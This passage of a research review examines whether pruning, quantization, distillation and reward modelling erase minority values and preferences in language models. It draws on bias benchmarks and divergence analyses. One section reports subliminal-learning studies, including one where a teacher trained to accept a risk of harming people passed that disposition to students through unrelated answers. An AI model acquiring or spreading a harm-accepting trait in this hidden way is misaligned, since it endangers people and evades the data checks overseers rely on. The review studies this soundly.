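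The tail facts that a model could recall may also have been firmly stored. Given the frequency threshold that Gu and colleagues found, the tail questions that a model answers correctly may concern facts that appeared in its training data more often than their page views suggest. This selection would explain why those facts need not be fragile, but not by itself why they were sturdier than head facts, which were selected the same way. This explanation is untested too. Researchers could test it by matching head and tail questions on the probability that the original model assigned to the right answer, then comparing their losses.

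The sample text used for compression is a less likely cause, because magnitude pruning uses no sample and also favoured the tail at 50 per cent sparsity. Several other pruning methods estimate which weights matter by running the model on a sample. For most of them, the sample in this study was 32 passages of 512 tokens, about 16,000 tokens in all. That is too short to mention more than a few of PopQA's subjects, popular or obscure, which could explain why head facts had little protection under those methods.

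None of these models was trained further after pruning. The theories that predict a loss of rare features describe a learner making the best use of limited capacity, but a model pruned in one pass cannot reorganize its remaining weights. Hooker and colleagues kept training their image classifiers while pruning them, so common classes could take over capacity from other classes. This difference might explain some of the conflict between the two sets of results, but testing it would require pruning the same language model with and without retraining.

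### Uncertain answers flip

Quantization changes every weight slightly instead of deleting some of them. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with 50 quantized versions, using about 85,000 questions from 13 social bias tests. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the original model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for the options, scaled from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as uncertain if the entropy was above 0.66 and confident if it was 0.33 or below.

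| Type of question | Uncertain answers that changed | In between | Confident answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous situations (BBQ) | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| Polarizing questions (BiasLens) | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| Continuing a story (StereoSet) | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Predicting loan defaults (Credit) | 11% | 0% | 0% |

To test whether uncertainty causes the changes, the researchers fine-tuned one version of the smallest model to be more certain of its answers and another to be less certain. After 4-bit quantization, the less certain version's answers changed more often. The researchers acknowledge that fine-tuning may have altered other things too, so the experiment supports a causal link but does not prove it.

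A simple example shows why confident answers are so much more stable. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and quantization adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities). A 55-to-45 preference has log-odds of 0.2, so the error will reverse it about 34 per cent of the time. A 95-to-5 preference has log-odds of 2.9, so the error will almost never reverse it.

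A tiny change in preference can flip a model's answer. An error of −0.25 lowers the 55 per cent preference to 49 per cent. A model that always gives its most probable answer will now give the opposite answer, but a model that samples its answers will behave almost as before.

Uncertainty is a different kind of weakness from rarity. The mourning custom is rare in the data, but a model that leaves the dead person's name out of 19 letters in 20 is confident about it, so rounding its weights should seldom reverse its choice. Conversely, a model may be nearly undecided on a question that divides people everywhere, even if its training text is full of arguments about it. In Tran and colleagues' bound, rarity mostly affects the slope and uncertainty mostly affects the curvature. Mild and erratic preferences are therefore at risk of flipping, but rare ones are not necessarily.

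The two weaknesses probably often occur together, because a model that has seen few examples of a custom may be unsure when it applies. Hua and colleagues didn't measure how often the training data covered the subject of each question, so their results can't separate the two.

Dropping a value would shift a model's answers in a consistent direction, but Hua and colleagues found that answers flipped from biased to unbiased about as often as the reverse. The model's average preference can therefore survive even when many individual answers change. Such flipping is closer to adding noise to a value than to removing it.

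Averages can also hide changes for particular groups. The share of biased answers to questions about men rose by 18.6 points in one quantized model, and the share for questions about short people fell by 14.1 points in another. Across all models, the average changes were only +1.6 and −1.1 points. The extreme cases call for caution because they are the largest of many comparisons, and only 64 questions were about short people.

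### When a model stops saying "I don't know"

Most of these studies use BBQ, which describes a situation involving two people and asks a question about them. In its ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. Pruning can destroy this refusal to judge people without evidence, which is close to a value in its own right.

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned three models to various degrees and asked them 12,148 of these questions, five times each. One of their pruning methods was Wanda, which scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signal it receives on sample text, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. The table shows how often each model gave a stereotyped answer or correctly answered that it couldn't tell.

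| Model | Stereotyped, original | Stereotyped, 50% pruned | Stereotyped, 70% pruned | "Can't tell", original | "Can't tell", 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 92.9% | 33.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 60.5% | 26.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 79.8% | 27.0% |

Gemma seems to have a threshold. It behaved normally with half its weights removed, then lost almost all of its caution somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent removal. But its final scores are almost exactly a third for each type of answer, which is what random choice would produce, so it may have lost its caution because it could no longer process the questions properly.

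Mistral's result is more worrying. With half its weights removed, the model gave stereotyped answers 52 per cent of the time, well above chance. Its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3.5 per cent, so a developer who checked nothing else would have seen almost nothing wrong. The model could still handle language, but it guessed much more often, and its guesses followed the stereotypes.

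Rath and Maliakkal also report that 48 to 59 per cent of questions that had never received a stereotyped answer received one after 70 per cent Wanda pruning. They contrast this with the 21 per cent of answers that flipped under quantization in Hua and colleagues' study. The figures aren't comparable, because Rath and Maliakkal counted a question if even one of its five answers was stereotyped. A model picking independently at random would meet that condition 87 per cent of the time ($1 - (2/3)^5$).

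The results for caution show that an average measure of quality can stay nearly constant while something people care about largely disappears. They don't show that weak values are lost first, because the study didn't compare caution with other values.

### Why the studies of bias disagree

Some researchers have found that compression makes models more biased, and others that it makes them less so. Even the same compressed model can look less biased on one test and more biased on another. In *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) quantized Llama-3.1-8B to 3 bits with a method called AWQ. The original model gave a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than its anti-stereotyped counterpart 73.4 per cent of the time. For the quantized model the figure was 66.7 per cent, which is closer to the neutral 50. But on ambiguous BBQ questions,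 where the model had to produce an answer, quantization raised the bias score from 3.8 to 13.0.

Both results could come from the same damage. Noise in the weights would weaken any preference, including a preference for stereotyped sentences. It would also weaken the model's tendency to answer that nobody can tell, leaving more chances for its remaining stereotypes to show. So the first test measures how much of the stereotype survives, while the second also depends on how often the model still answers that nobody can tell.

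The effect also depends on how severe the compression is. Hua and colleagues found that 8-bit quantization significantly changed about 2 per cent of overall bias scores, while the 4-bit methods changed 9 to 13 per cent. Marcuzzi and colleagues also found the clearest harm under aggressive compression. At the most extreme settings, a model's answers become nearly random, and differences between groups can shrink simply because the model does badly for everyone.

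The number of bits is still a poor guide to the damage when methods differ. In *UniComp*, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79 per cent on BBQ before compression. It scored 76 per cent after AWQ cut its weights to 4 bits, but 57 per cent after SmoothQuant cut its weights and activations to 8 bits. The 8-bit method that Hua and colleagues found mild did not quantize the activations.

Models also respond differently to the same pruning. When Wanda pruning removed half of the weights, Llama kept 64 per cent of its original BBQ score and Qwen-2.5-7B kept 95 per cent. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, 70 per cent Wanda pruning lowered Llama's preference for stereotyped answers about occupations by 12.9 points and raised Gemma's by 11.1.

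The same numbers can support opposite conclusions, depending on the measure chosen. In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed layers from the part of a speech recognition system that processes sound, and retrained the small component connecting it to a language model. They then measured the word error rate, roughly the percentage of words the system got wrong. Black speakers had the highest rate throughout, and Asian speakers had the lowest or nearly the lowest.

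| | Original | Eight of 32 layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, Asian speakers | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| Error rate, Black speakers | 27.2% | 51.0% |
| Gap between them | 13.5 points | 24.5 points |
| Ratio between them | 1.99 | 1.92 |

Errors roughly doubled for both groups, so the gap between their error rates nearly doubled while the ratio fell slightly. If we treat 100 minus the error rate as accuracy, the pruned system kept 85 per cent of its original accuracy for Asian speakers and 67 per cent for Black speakers. Pruning therefore harmed Black speakers more as measured by the gap and by retained accuracy, and slightly less as measured by the ratio. Retained accuracy is the measure that fits the conjecture.

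Removing only two layers improved the overall error rate from 21.6 to 21.1 per cent but raised it for Black speakers from 27.2 to 28.1 per cent. A group that starts at a disadvantage doesn't always fall further behind, though. In Common Voice, a second collection of recordings, speakers with Indian and South Asian accents began with 1.42 times the error rate of American speakers, and the ratio was 1.39 after the system had lost eight layers.

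### Moral and cultural values

Stereotypes are a poor substitute for values, and a model that loses a stereotype may have improved. Few studies measure moral or cultural values before and after compression, but *UniComp* comes closer than most. Its ethics measure, which draws partly on a set of moral dilemmas called MoralChoice, covers moral judgments, the choice of morally appropriate actions, and a model's awareness of its own role. *UniComp* compares each compressed model with the original but averages the results, as it does for fairness, so the loss of one unusual moral judgment might barely change the average.

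*UniComp* also tests something closer to culture. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions in English. Global-MMLU-Lite has similar questions in many languages, and some of the questions require knowledge of particular cultures. Most models have read far more English than anything else, so one might expect compression to lower their scores more on Global-MMLU-Lite.

| Model and compression | Retained on MMLU | Retained on Global-MMLU-Lite |
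|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, half pruned with Wanda | 66% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit GPTQ | 100% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, half pruned with Wanda | 93% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, two of every four weights pruned with Wanda | 76% | 67% |

Three of these four cases fit that expectation, and the pruned Llama shows the opposite. Subtracting the 25 per cent expected from guessing doesn't change the order in any of them. On balance, the evidence suggests a greater loss in the less common languages, but knowing facts about a culture is different from sharing or respecting its values.

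A better test would need no new training. Researchers could ask a model and its compressed copies to estimate how people in each country answer the World Values Survey, as the study of global opinion did with models of different sizes. They could then sort the estimates by how confident the original model was and by how much text about the country its training data probably contained. If confident estimates for rarely discussed countries survived compression and uncertain estimates for widely discussed ones didn't, uncertainty would matter more than rarity. The opposite result would be the first direct sign that compression drops values because they are rare.

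## Does a distilled student lose the teacher's less common answers?

A distilled student can learn to use its limited capacity wherever that lowers the loss most, so it is closer than a model pruned in one pass to the situation the theory describes. But a student of any size can lose an answer if the training examples don't contain it or the loss hardly penalizes leaving it out. A missing answer is evidence about capacity only if the student lacks the room to represent when that answer applies.

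### One answer per question

Suppose a teacher gives one answer to a question 90 per cent of the time and a minority answer the other 10 per cent. If a developer records only the teacher's most probable answer, the minority answer never reaches the student, however large the student is. If the developer samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, the minority answer appears in about a tenth of the examples. Sampling at a lower *temperature*, a setting that exaggerates the differences between probabilities, makes the minority answer rarer without excluding it. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them, which leaves the minority answer with 1.2 per cent.

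Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained simple classifiers only on their teachers' top answers. One task was to predict which of seven types of forest covers a plot of land. The student had the same design as its teacher and was about as accurate (71.69 per cent against 71.75), but the average entropy of its predictions fell by about half, from 0.80 to 0.41. Cui and Pei don't count this change as significant because the two averages are within overlapping ranges of one standard deviation, but those ranges describe how much individual predictions vary, and an average over 10,000 test cases is far more precise. Since the two models had the same capacity, training on top answers alone probably caused the loss of uncertainty. On several other datasets, entropy barely changed.

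The same researchers trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on GPT-2's answers to biomedical questions, with one sampled answer per question. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. Cui and Pei suggest that a student that sees only one answer to each question learns that answer instead of the teacher's range of answers. The effect may depend on the set-up, because in another of their experiments, 20 students learned from one fixed set of answers and varied slightly more than the teacher.

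Recording only one answer per question is riskiest for values that few questions touch on. If ten questions involve a custom and the teacher gives the minority answer to each 10 per cent of the time, there is a 35 per cent chance that the minority answer never appears in the student's training data. With five answers per question, the chance is 0.5 per cent. Cui and Pei recommend recording several answers, which helped somewhat in their experiment. The spread of the teacher's answers to a question explained 7 per cent of the variation in the student's spread when one answer was recorded per question, and 14 per cent when five were.

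For numerical outputs, they average $k$ answers, which cuts the variance of the noise to $1/k$ of its value for a single answer. But averaging would be a poor way to preserve disagreement. If nine people rate an action 1 and the tenth rates it 5, the average is 1.4, which doesn't show that one person strongly disagreed.

A model may underweight a minority view even when the view appears in the training data at its true rate. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on survey answers that mixed the majority views of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in 11 different proportions. On questions the training covered, the models gave the more common view more weight than it had in the data. This held even when the researchers scored the full answer probabilities instead of just the top answer.

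### Forward and reverse KL

A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on those directly. The usual loss is KL divergence, which gives different results depending on which model comes first. If $t_i$ and $s_i$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer $i$, then

$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_i t_i \log_2 \frac{t_i}{s_i}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_i s_i \log_2 \frac{s_i}{t_i}$$

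Forward KL weights errors by how often the teacher gives an answer, and reverse KL by how often the student does. If a student never gives an answer that the teacher gives 10 per cent of the time, forward KL is infinite, but reverse KL is only 0.15 bits. For an answer the teacher gives 1 per cent of the time, reverse KL is about 0.015 bits. Training on randomly sampled teacher text amounts to minimizing forward KL.

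The choice between the two divergences matters only when the student can't match the teacher or hasn't yet done so, because both are zero once it does. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, studied this situation with a one-layer student that had to learn a separate set of word probabilities for each of many contexts. The number of contexts such a student can fit is proportional to its parameter count, so adding contexts has much the same effect as shrinking the student.

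With few contexts, the student ended up with nearly the same entropy as the teacher under either divergence. With more, forward KL raised its entropy. Zucchet and Linderman prove that at an optimum, averaged over contexts,

$$H(\text{student}) = H(\text{teacher}) + \text{forward KL}$$

so whatever the student fails to match shows up as extra uncertainty. Reverse KL usually lowered entropy. But when there were too many contexts, or the teacher spread its probability over too many words, reverse KL abruptly began to raise entropy as well. One part of reverse KL draws the student towards the teacher's likely answers, and another part rewards the student for spreading its probability. The flatter the teacher's distribution, the weaker the first part becomes.

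In real language models, Zucchet and Linderman found only the usual pattern, in which forward KL raises the student's entropy and reverse KL lowers it. They distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, and the pattern held for every teacher they used. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), which applied distillation during pretraining, also found that most successful students became less confident while predicting text better. These results count against the idea that a small student always narrows towards the majority's answer.

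Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, attribute the narrowing of the student's outputs under reverse KL to its gradient, which keeps pushing up the target word's probability even after the student matches the teacher and gives only weak guidance on the other words.

To save computation, developers often compare the student and teacher on only the teacher's $k$ most likely words. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the student's total probability outside the top $k$ steadily increased when training rescaled the top $k$ probabilities to add up to one. The student produced more unlikely words, but the training did not tie them to the teacher's rare answers. A measure of variety could therefore improve while the minority answers disappear.

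### Less variety at the same size

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Directed Distillation*, studied a form of reverse-KL training that takes little compute. The student writes the text, and the teacher scores only the words the student chose. Teacher and student were versions of the same model, so the student had enough capacity to match the teacher. The table shows the percentage of problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition that the 4-billion-parameter models solved.

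| | One attempt | Best of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 22.5% | 56.7% |
| Teacher | 53.5% | 73.3% |
| Student after distillation | 51.8% | 65.7% |
| Student after corrected distillation | 53.3% | 70.0% |

Distillation gave the student about 95 per cent of the teacher's advantage when each had one attempt at a problem, but only 54 per cent when each had 16. The remaining gap at 16 attempts is small, about two of the competition's 30 problems, but the student's best-of-16 score was also lower than the teacher's in the other seven comparisons, by up to 5 points.

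Most of the loss of variety came from words on which the student and the teacher already nearly agreed. Each update on these words made a likely word only very slightly more likely, but the many updates added up. When Yang and colleagues weakened them, the student recovered much of the missing variety without an increase in size.

*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) describes a similar change in a coding agent trained on records of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work. The agent still used every type of action its teacher used, but it relied more on some of them, and the entropy of its choices was 0.41 bits lower. The comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't separate the effects of sampling, divergence and size.

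### A student that can't tell two contexts apart

For example, a teacher writes condolence letters, 5 per cent of them to families from a community whose mourning custom is to avoid naming the dead. The teacher leaves out the dead person's name in 90 per cent of those letters and 10 per cent of the others. The student lacks the capacity to represent which community a family belongs to, so it must leave out the name with the same probability, $q$, in every letter.

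Under forward KL, the best $q$ is the average of the teacher's probabilities:

$$q = 0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.14$$

Under reverse KL, the best choice averages the log-odds instead:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = 0.95 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx -1.98 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \approx 0.12$$

Depending on which divergence the developer chose, the student includes the name in 86 or 88 per cent of ordinary letters, close to the teacher's 90. In letters to the community, the teacher leaves out the name 90 per cent of the time, but the student leaves it out only 14 or 12 per cent of the time. A model that had never encountered the custom would leave it out 10 per cent of the time, so the custom has almost vanished with either divergence. Better sampling wouldn't help, since these figures already assume that the student learns from the teacher's exact probabilities.

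The student's answers are nevertheless more varied than the teacher's. The teacher's average entropy is 0.47 bits per letter, and the student's is 0.58 under forward KL. The difference of about 0.115 bits equals the remaining forward KL, as Zucchet and Linderman's formula requires. Reverse KL also raises entropy here, to 0.53 bits. A model with high entropy gives a range of answers, but it may not give them to the right people.

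The choice of divergence matters more when the teacher's probabilities are more extreme. Suppose the teacher leaves out the name in only 0.1 per cent of ordinary letters. The student then leaves it out in 4.6 per cent under forward KL and 0.16 per cent under reverse KL, and reverse KL now makes the student less varied than the teacher. Forward KL preserves some of the custom, but a family from the community would still see it followed in fewer than one letter in 20.

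A slightly larger student could learn to distinguish the two groups of families. In the original example, this would save 0.115 bits per letter, or about half that if the community received half as many letters. Whether the student would learn the distinction in training depends on what else the same capacity could improve, as with the rare biographies that competed with web text.

Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, found a similar loss in text and image classifiers. Bias in their study means relying on a shortcut that usually works, such as identifying a water bird by the water behind it. They compared accuracy on ordinary test cases with accuracy on cases where the shortcut fails. The gap was generally wider for students than for their teachers, and the smallest students lost the most. A larger teacher didn't reliably help. With the smallest student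 and standard training, using the next larger teacher widened the gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Compared with training models of the same size without a teacher, distillation improved performance on ordinary cases but made little difference on cases where the shortcut fails. This resembles a student keeping a general rule and losing the exceptions to it, although the exceptions here were unusual pictures and sentences, not minority values.

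For social bias, it is harder to tell what a student lost in distillation from what it copied from its teacher. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that distilled reasoning models had a stereotype rate of 10.5 per cent on benign prompts, against 4.9 per cent for instruction-tuned models. The instruction-tuned models were not the teachers, so the students may have copied their teachers' stereotypes.

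No published study appears to isolate the effect of capacity on minority values in distillation. Researchers could test this by training students of several sizes on one teacher's full probabilities, with the same prompts and divergence, and scoring common and rare norms separately. Including a student as large as the teacher would show how much of the loss of rare norms was due to causes other than size.

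### Copies of copies

Small losses can add up when each new model learns from the output of the one before. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes the best-known work on this, by Shumailov and colleagues. In that work, rare events disappear from the output early, and later the whole distribution shrinks until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

Sampling alone can produce the early stage. Suppose 1 letter in 1,000 follows a custom, and each new model trains on 2,000 letters written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, the first batch has a 14 per cent chance of containing no such letter, in which case the custom can't come back. The chance of loss rises to about 54 per cent by the fifth generation and 71 per cent by the tenth. A custom that appears in 1 letter in 10 is practically certain to survive ten generations.

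The conjecture predicts this pattern, in which weakly expressed values disappear and strong ones remain intact, but the models in the example have unlimited capacity. Limited capacity can add to the loss. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three errors that accumulate over generations. One of them, functional expressivity error, comes from limits on what a model can represent. The other two come from finite samples and imperfect training.

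According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), model collapse is inevitable regardless of capacity when synthetic data replaces real data in every generation, but models can remain stable when developers add synthetic data to the real data they already have. The paper also cites an argument that collapse may harm low-resource languages and marginalized communities earlier and more severely, because they often lie in the tails of the data distribution. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree, and that some think accumulating data only delays collapse.

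Keeping the original letters keeps the custom in the training data. But after nine synthetic batches of the same size are added, the originals make up only a tenth of the total. If the custom is absent from the synthetic letters, its overall frequency is 1 in 10,000, which may be too rare for a small model to learn.

### Traits that the data never mention

A student can also acquire a trait that its training examples never express. In the original experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a student on its output. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too.

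Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student on *any* of the teacher's outputs also moves the rest of its behaviour towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that a shared starting point is required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared starting point isn't required, although it makes a large difference when students learn from sampled numbers.

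Researchers gave small Pythia teacher models a favourite animal and counted a transfer when a student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did. Transfer occurred in 97 per cent of runs when teacher and student came from the same model, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, transfer occurred in 19 per cent of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, a shared starting point gave no consistent advantage.

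Opinions can spread in the same way. Liu and colleagues took versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each favouring the survey answers of one of two groups, and had them answer ordinary reasoning, knowledge and mathematics questions. They then trained students with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the answers to these ordinary questions. The students' opinions shifted towards their teacher's, even in students from other model families and on survey questions that the teacher's opinion training hadn't covered.

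In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) did something similar with a value that matters more for safety. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harming people to reach a goal and another copy to avoid that risk. Both then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept questions that both had answered correctly. In later tests, the first teacher avoided harm in 25 per cent of scenarios and the second in 56 per cent. The corresponding figures were 31 and 59 per cent for students based on Qwen2.5-7B, and 28 and 52 per cent for students based on Granite-4.1-8B. Both student models were much smaller than the teachers, and Granite is from a different family, but their students still showed most of the difference between the teachers. Transfer from Mistral teachers was weaker.

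The other teacher would have chosen all but about 2 per cent of the words in the answers. When Tang and Yen left that 2 per cent out of the training loss, the difference between the Granite students shrank from 23.5 to 9.5 points, and the difference between the Qwen students shrank from 27.7 to 19.6.

The amount of text that mentions a value can therefore be a poor guide to how strongly the training data express it. A general disposition can change thousands of answers very slightly, and a student can learn it from their combined effect. This gives little reason to expect a student to keep the mourning custom, which affects only a few of the letters a teacher writes and may not affect its answers about chemistry at all.

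Stronger preferences also tended to transfer better in Tang and colleagues' experiments with sampled numbers. In their experiments with the teacher's full probabilities, they removed statements of the preference from a growing share of the documents that had instilled it in the teacher. The student's preference weakened steadily and became negligible only when none of the documents stated it, which looks more like a gradual decline than a threshold. In the same set of experiments, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference on to larger models but acquired little from them. In distillation, the smaller model usually learns from the larger one.

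## What happens to minority preferences in reward models?

Reward models often blend the preferences of the people who supply their training data, much as a distilled student that can't tell two communities apart gives both the same blend of customs. This happens even when the model has capacity to spare, because developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and train the model to give each response a single score for all users. Much of what looks like a small model dropping minority preferences is therefore aggregation loss, which would also occur in a larger model.

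### One score for two groups

Suppose that 80 per cent of people choose response A over response B with probability 0.9, while the other 20 per cent choose B with probability 0.9. The pooled rate for A is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

By the Bradley-Terry formula, the best score gap is $\ln(0.74/0.26) \approx 1.05$, the same as if everyone leaned mildly towards A.

People's picks have an entropy of 0.47 bits per comparison if the model is given each person's group, and 0.83 bits if it isn't. The extra 0.36 bits come from the missing information about who is choosing, and adding parameters can't reduce them.

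Some of the loss can happen before training. If a developer asks five people about each pair and records only the majority's choice, A wins 89 per cent of the time instead of 74 per cent. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent sociodemographic groups in this way.

Minority preferences lose more influence when the developer trains a language model to earn high scores. If most people prefer answer A to answer B, A scores higher, so a model that maximizes its expected score always answers A. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 51 to 49 split, in which the model would ignore almost half of the people. They call the near-total loss of minority opinions *preference collapse*. Their argument assumes a perfectly accurate reward model and a language model that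 can represent any mix of answers, so it doesn't depend on limited capacity.

In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. If $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives response $y$ the probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives A and B equally often and $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A 74 per cent of the time, which matches the pooled choices. At $\beta = 0.1$ the score gap counts ten times as much, and B appears about once in 35,000 answers. If the reference model already gives A 90 per cent of the time, the trained model gives A 96 per cent of the time even at $\beta = 1$. Stopping training early would soften these effects, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the training would still have the wrong target.

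They replace the penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the model maximizes the average of

$$r(y) - \log \pi(y)$$

The best policy is then $\pi(y) \propto e^{r(y)}$, which reproduces the 74-to-26 split whatever the reference model preferred. For real language, the method is restricted to responses that resemble natural text. Compared with standard training, it reduced the KL divergence between the trained model's answers and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the much smaller OPT-1.3B. Much of the mismatch remained in both models.

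The 26 per cent includes 8 points from members of the majority who picked B against their usual preference, so it doesn't measure the minority alone.

### What the representation discards and what no score can reconcile

In a typical reward model, a language model turns each response into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and a small final component turns the embedding into a score. The score can reflect only those differences between responses that the embedding captures, so capacity could matter here.

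Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this limit from the problem of disagreement. For a pair of responses, let $\bar p$ be the true pooled rate at which people pick the first. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of that rate over all pairs that look the same to the model, and let $\sigma(\Delta r)$ be the rate that the model's scores predict. The model's loss, beyond that of a predictor that knows every pooled rate, is exactly

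$$\mathcal{L}(r) - \mathcal{L}^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\right]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

Embedding loss comes from differences that the embedding discards, while agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. An embedding that keeps more detail lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost by exposing more conflicts.

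The example has three responses described by two yes-or-no features: $y_1 = (1,0)$, $y_2 = (0,1)$ and $y_3 = (1,1)$. People pick $y_1$ over $y_2$, $y_2$ over $y_3$ and $y_3$ over $y_1$, each two-thirds of the time. This cycle can arise even if everyone is rational, for example if three equal groups hold the rankings $y_1 y_2 y_3$, $y_2 y_3 y_1$ and $y_3 y_1 y_2$.

An embedding that keeps only the first feature can't distinguish $y_1$ from $y_3$, so it gives them the same score even though people prefer $y_3$ two to one. An embedding with both features can distinguish all three, but no set of scores fits all three preferences. Each two-to-one preference requires a gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so the gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but they add up to zero for any set of scores.

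The richer embedding does not help in this case. With either embedding, the best the model can do is give all three responses the same score, which loses about 0.08 bits per comparison. This loss is entirely embedding loss with one feature and entirely agreement cost with two.

Dong and colleagues measured the two terms on three sets of real preferences: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of sushi types (Sushi) and people's judgments of chatbot conversations (MT-Bench). They embedded each item with a pretrained sentence encoder and varied the number of dimensions. As they added dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose on all three sets, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. They found the same pattern for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

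A richer embedding that keeps everything in the coarser one cannot raise the lowest achievable total loss, because the model can ignore the added detail and assign the same scores as before. If the measured total rises, the cause must lie in how the researchers obtained or restricted the scores. Still, ordinary training may not find the best scores. In a simulation, Dong and colleagues alternated between fitting a reward model and shifting the responses towards those it scored highly, and the total loss grew over ten rounds.

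In the 80-to-20 example, the embedding loss and the agreement cost are both zero, because a score gap of 1.05 reproduces the pooled rate of 74 per cent exactly. The 0.36 bits lost by not knowing who is choosing are part of the baseline, $\mathcal{L}^*$. A reward model can therefore be perfect by this standard and still lead a language model to ignore the minority.

### When the number of dimensions is limited

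Capacity matters more directly in models that give each person their own scores. In *low-rank reward modelling*, everyone shares $K$ basic scoring rules, and each person has a list of $K$ weights that says how much each rule counts for them. If $e(y)$ is a response's embedding, $V$ the matrix of shared rules and $w_u$ person $u$'s weights, then

$$r_u(y) = e(y)^\top V w_u$$

The model can now score the same letter differently for someone who wants the dead named and someone who doesn't. But it has to represent every difference between people in $K$ shared dimensions, and $K$ is usually small.

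Suppose a fraction $p$ of people hold a preference of strength $a$ and everyone else is indifferent. The average strength is $pa$, and the variance across people is

$$p a^2 - (pa)^2 = p(1-p)\,a^2$$

If the model keeps the $K$ independent dimensions with the most variance, it drops the others completely, much as reverse water-filling gives no bits to components below the water level. A small group can make up for its size only if its members care more. The table shows how strongly they must care for their preference to have as much variance as one that half the population holds.

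| Share of people with the preference | Strength needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 5% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 15.8 |

A 5 per cent minority must hold its preference roughly 2.3 times as strongly as half the population holds another for the two to have equal variance. If three equally strong preferences were held by 50, 20 and 5 per cent of people, a model with room for two dimensions would drop the 5 per cent preference. If that preference were twice as strong as the others, its variance would be 0.19, against 0.16 for the 20 per cent preference, and the model would drop the 20 per cent preference instead.

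A model is also more likely to represent a small group whose members differ from everyone else in several ways at once. If the same 5 per cent of people hold six unusual preferences, each of strength 1, those preferences lie along a single direction with a variance of $6 \times 0.0475 = 0.285$, which is more than the 0.25 of a single preference held by half the population. A community with its own customs on mourning, hospitality, gifts and other matters may therefore get a dimension in the model, while people who share only the mourning custom do not. Because that dimension would represent all the customs together, the model would misjudge anyone who kept only some of them.

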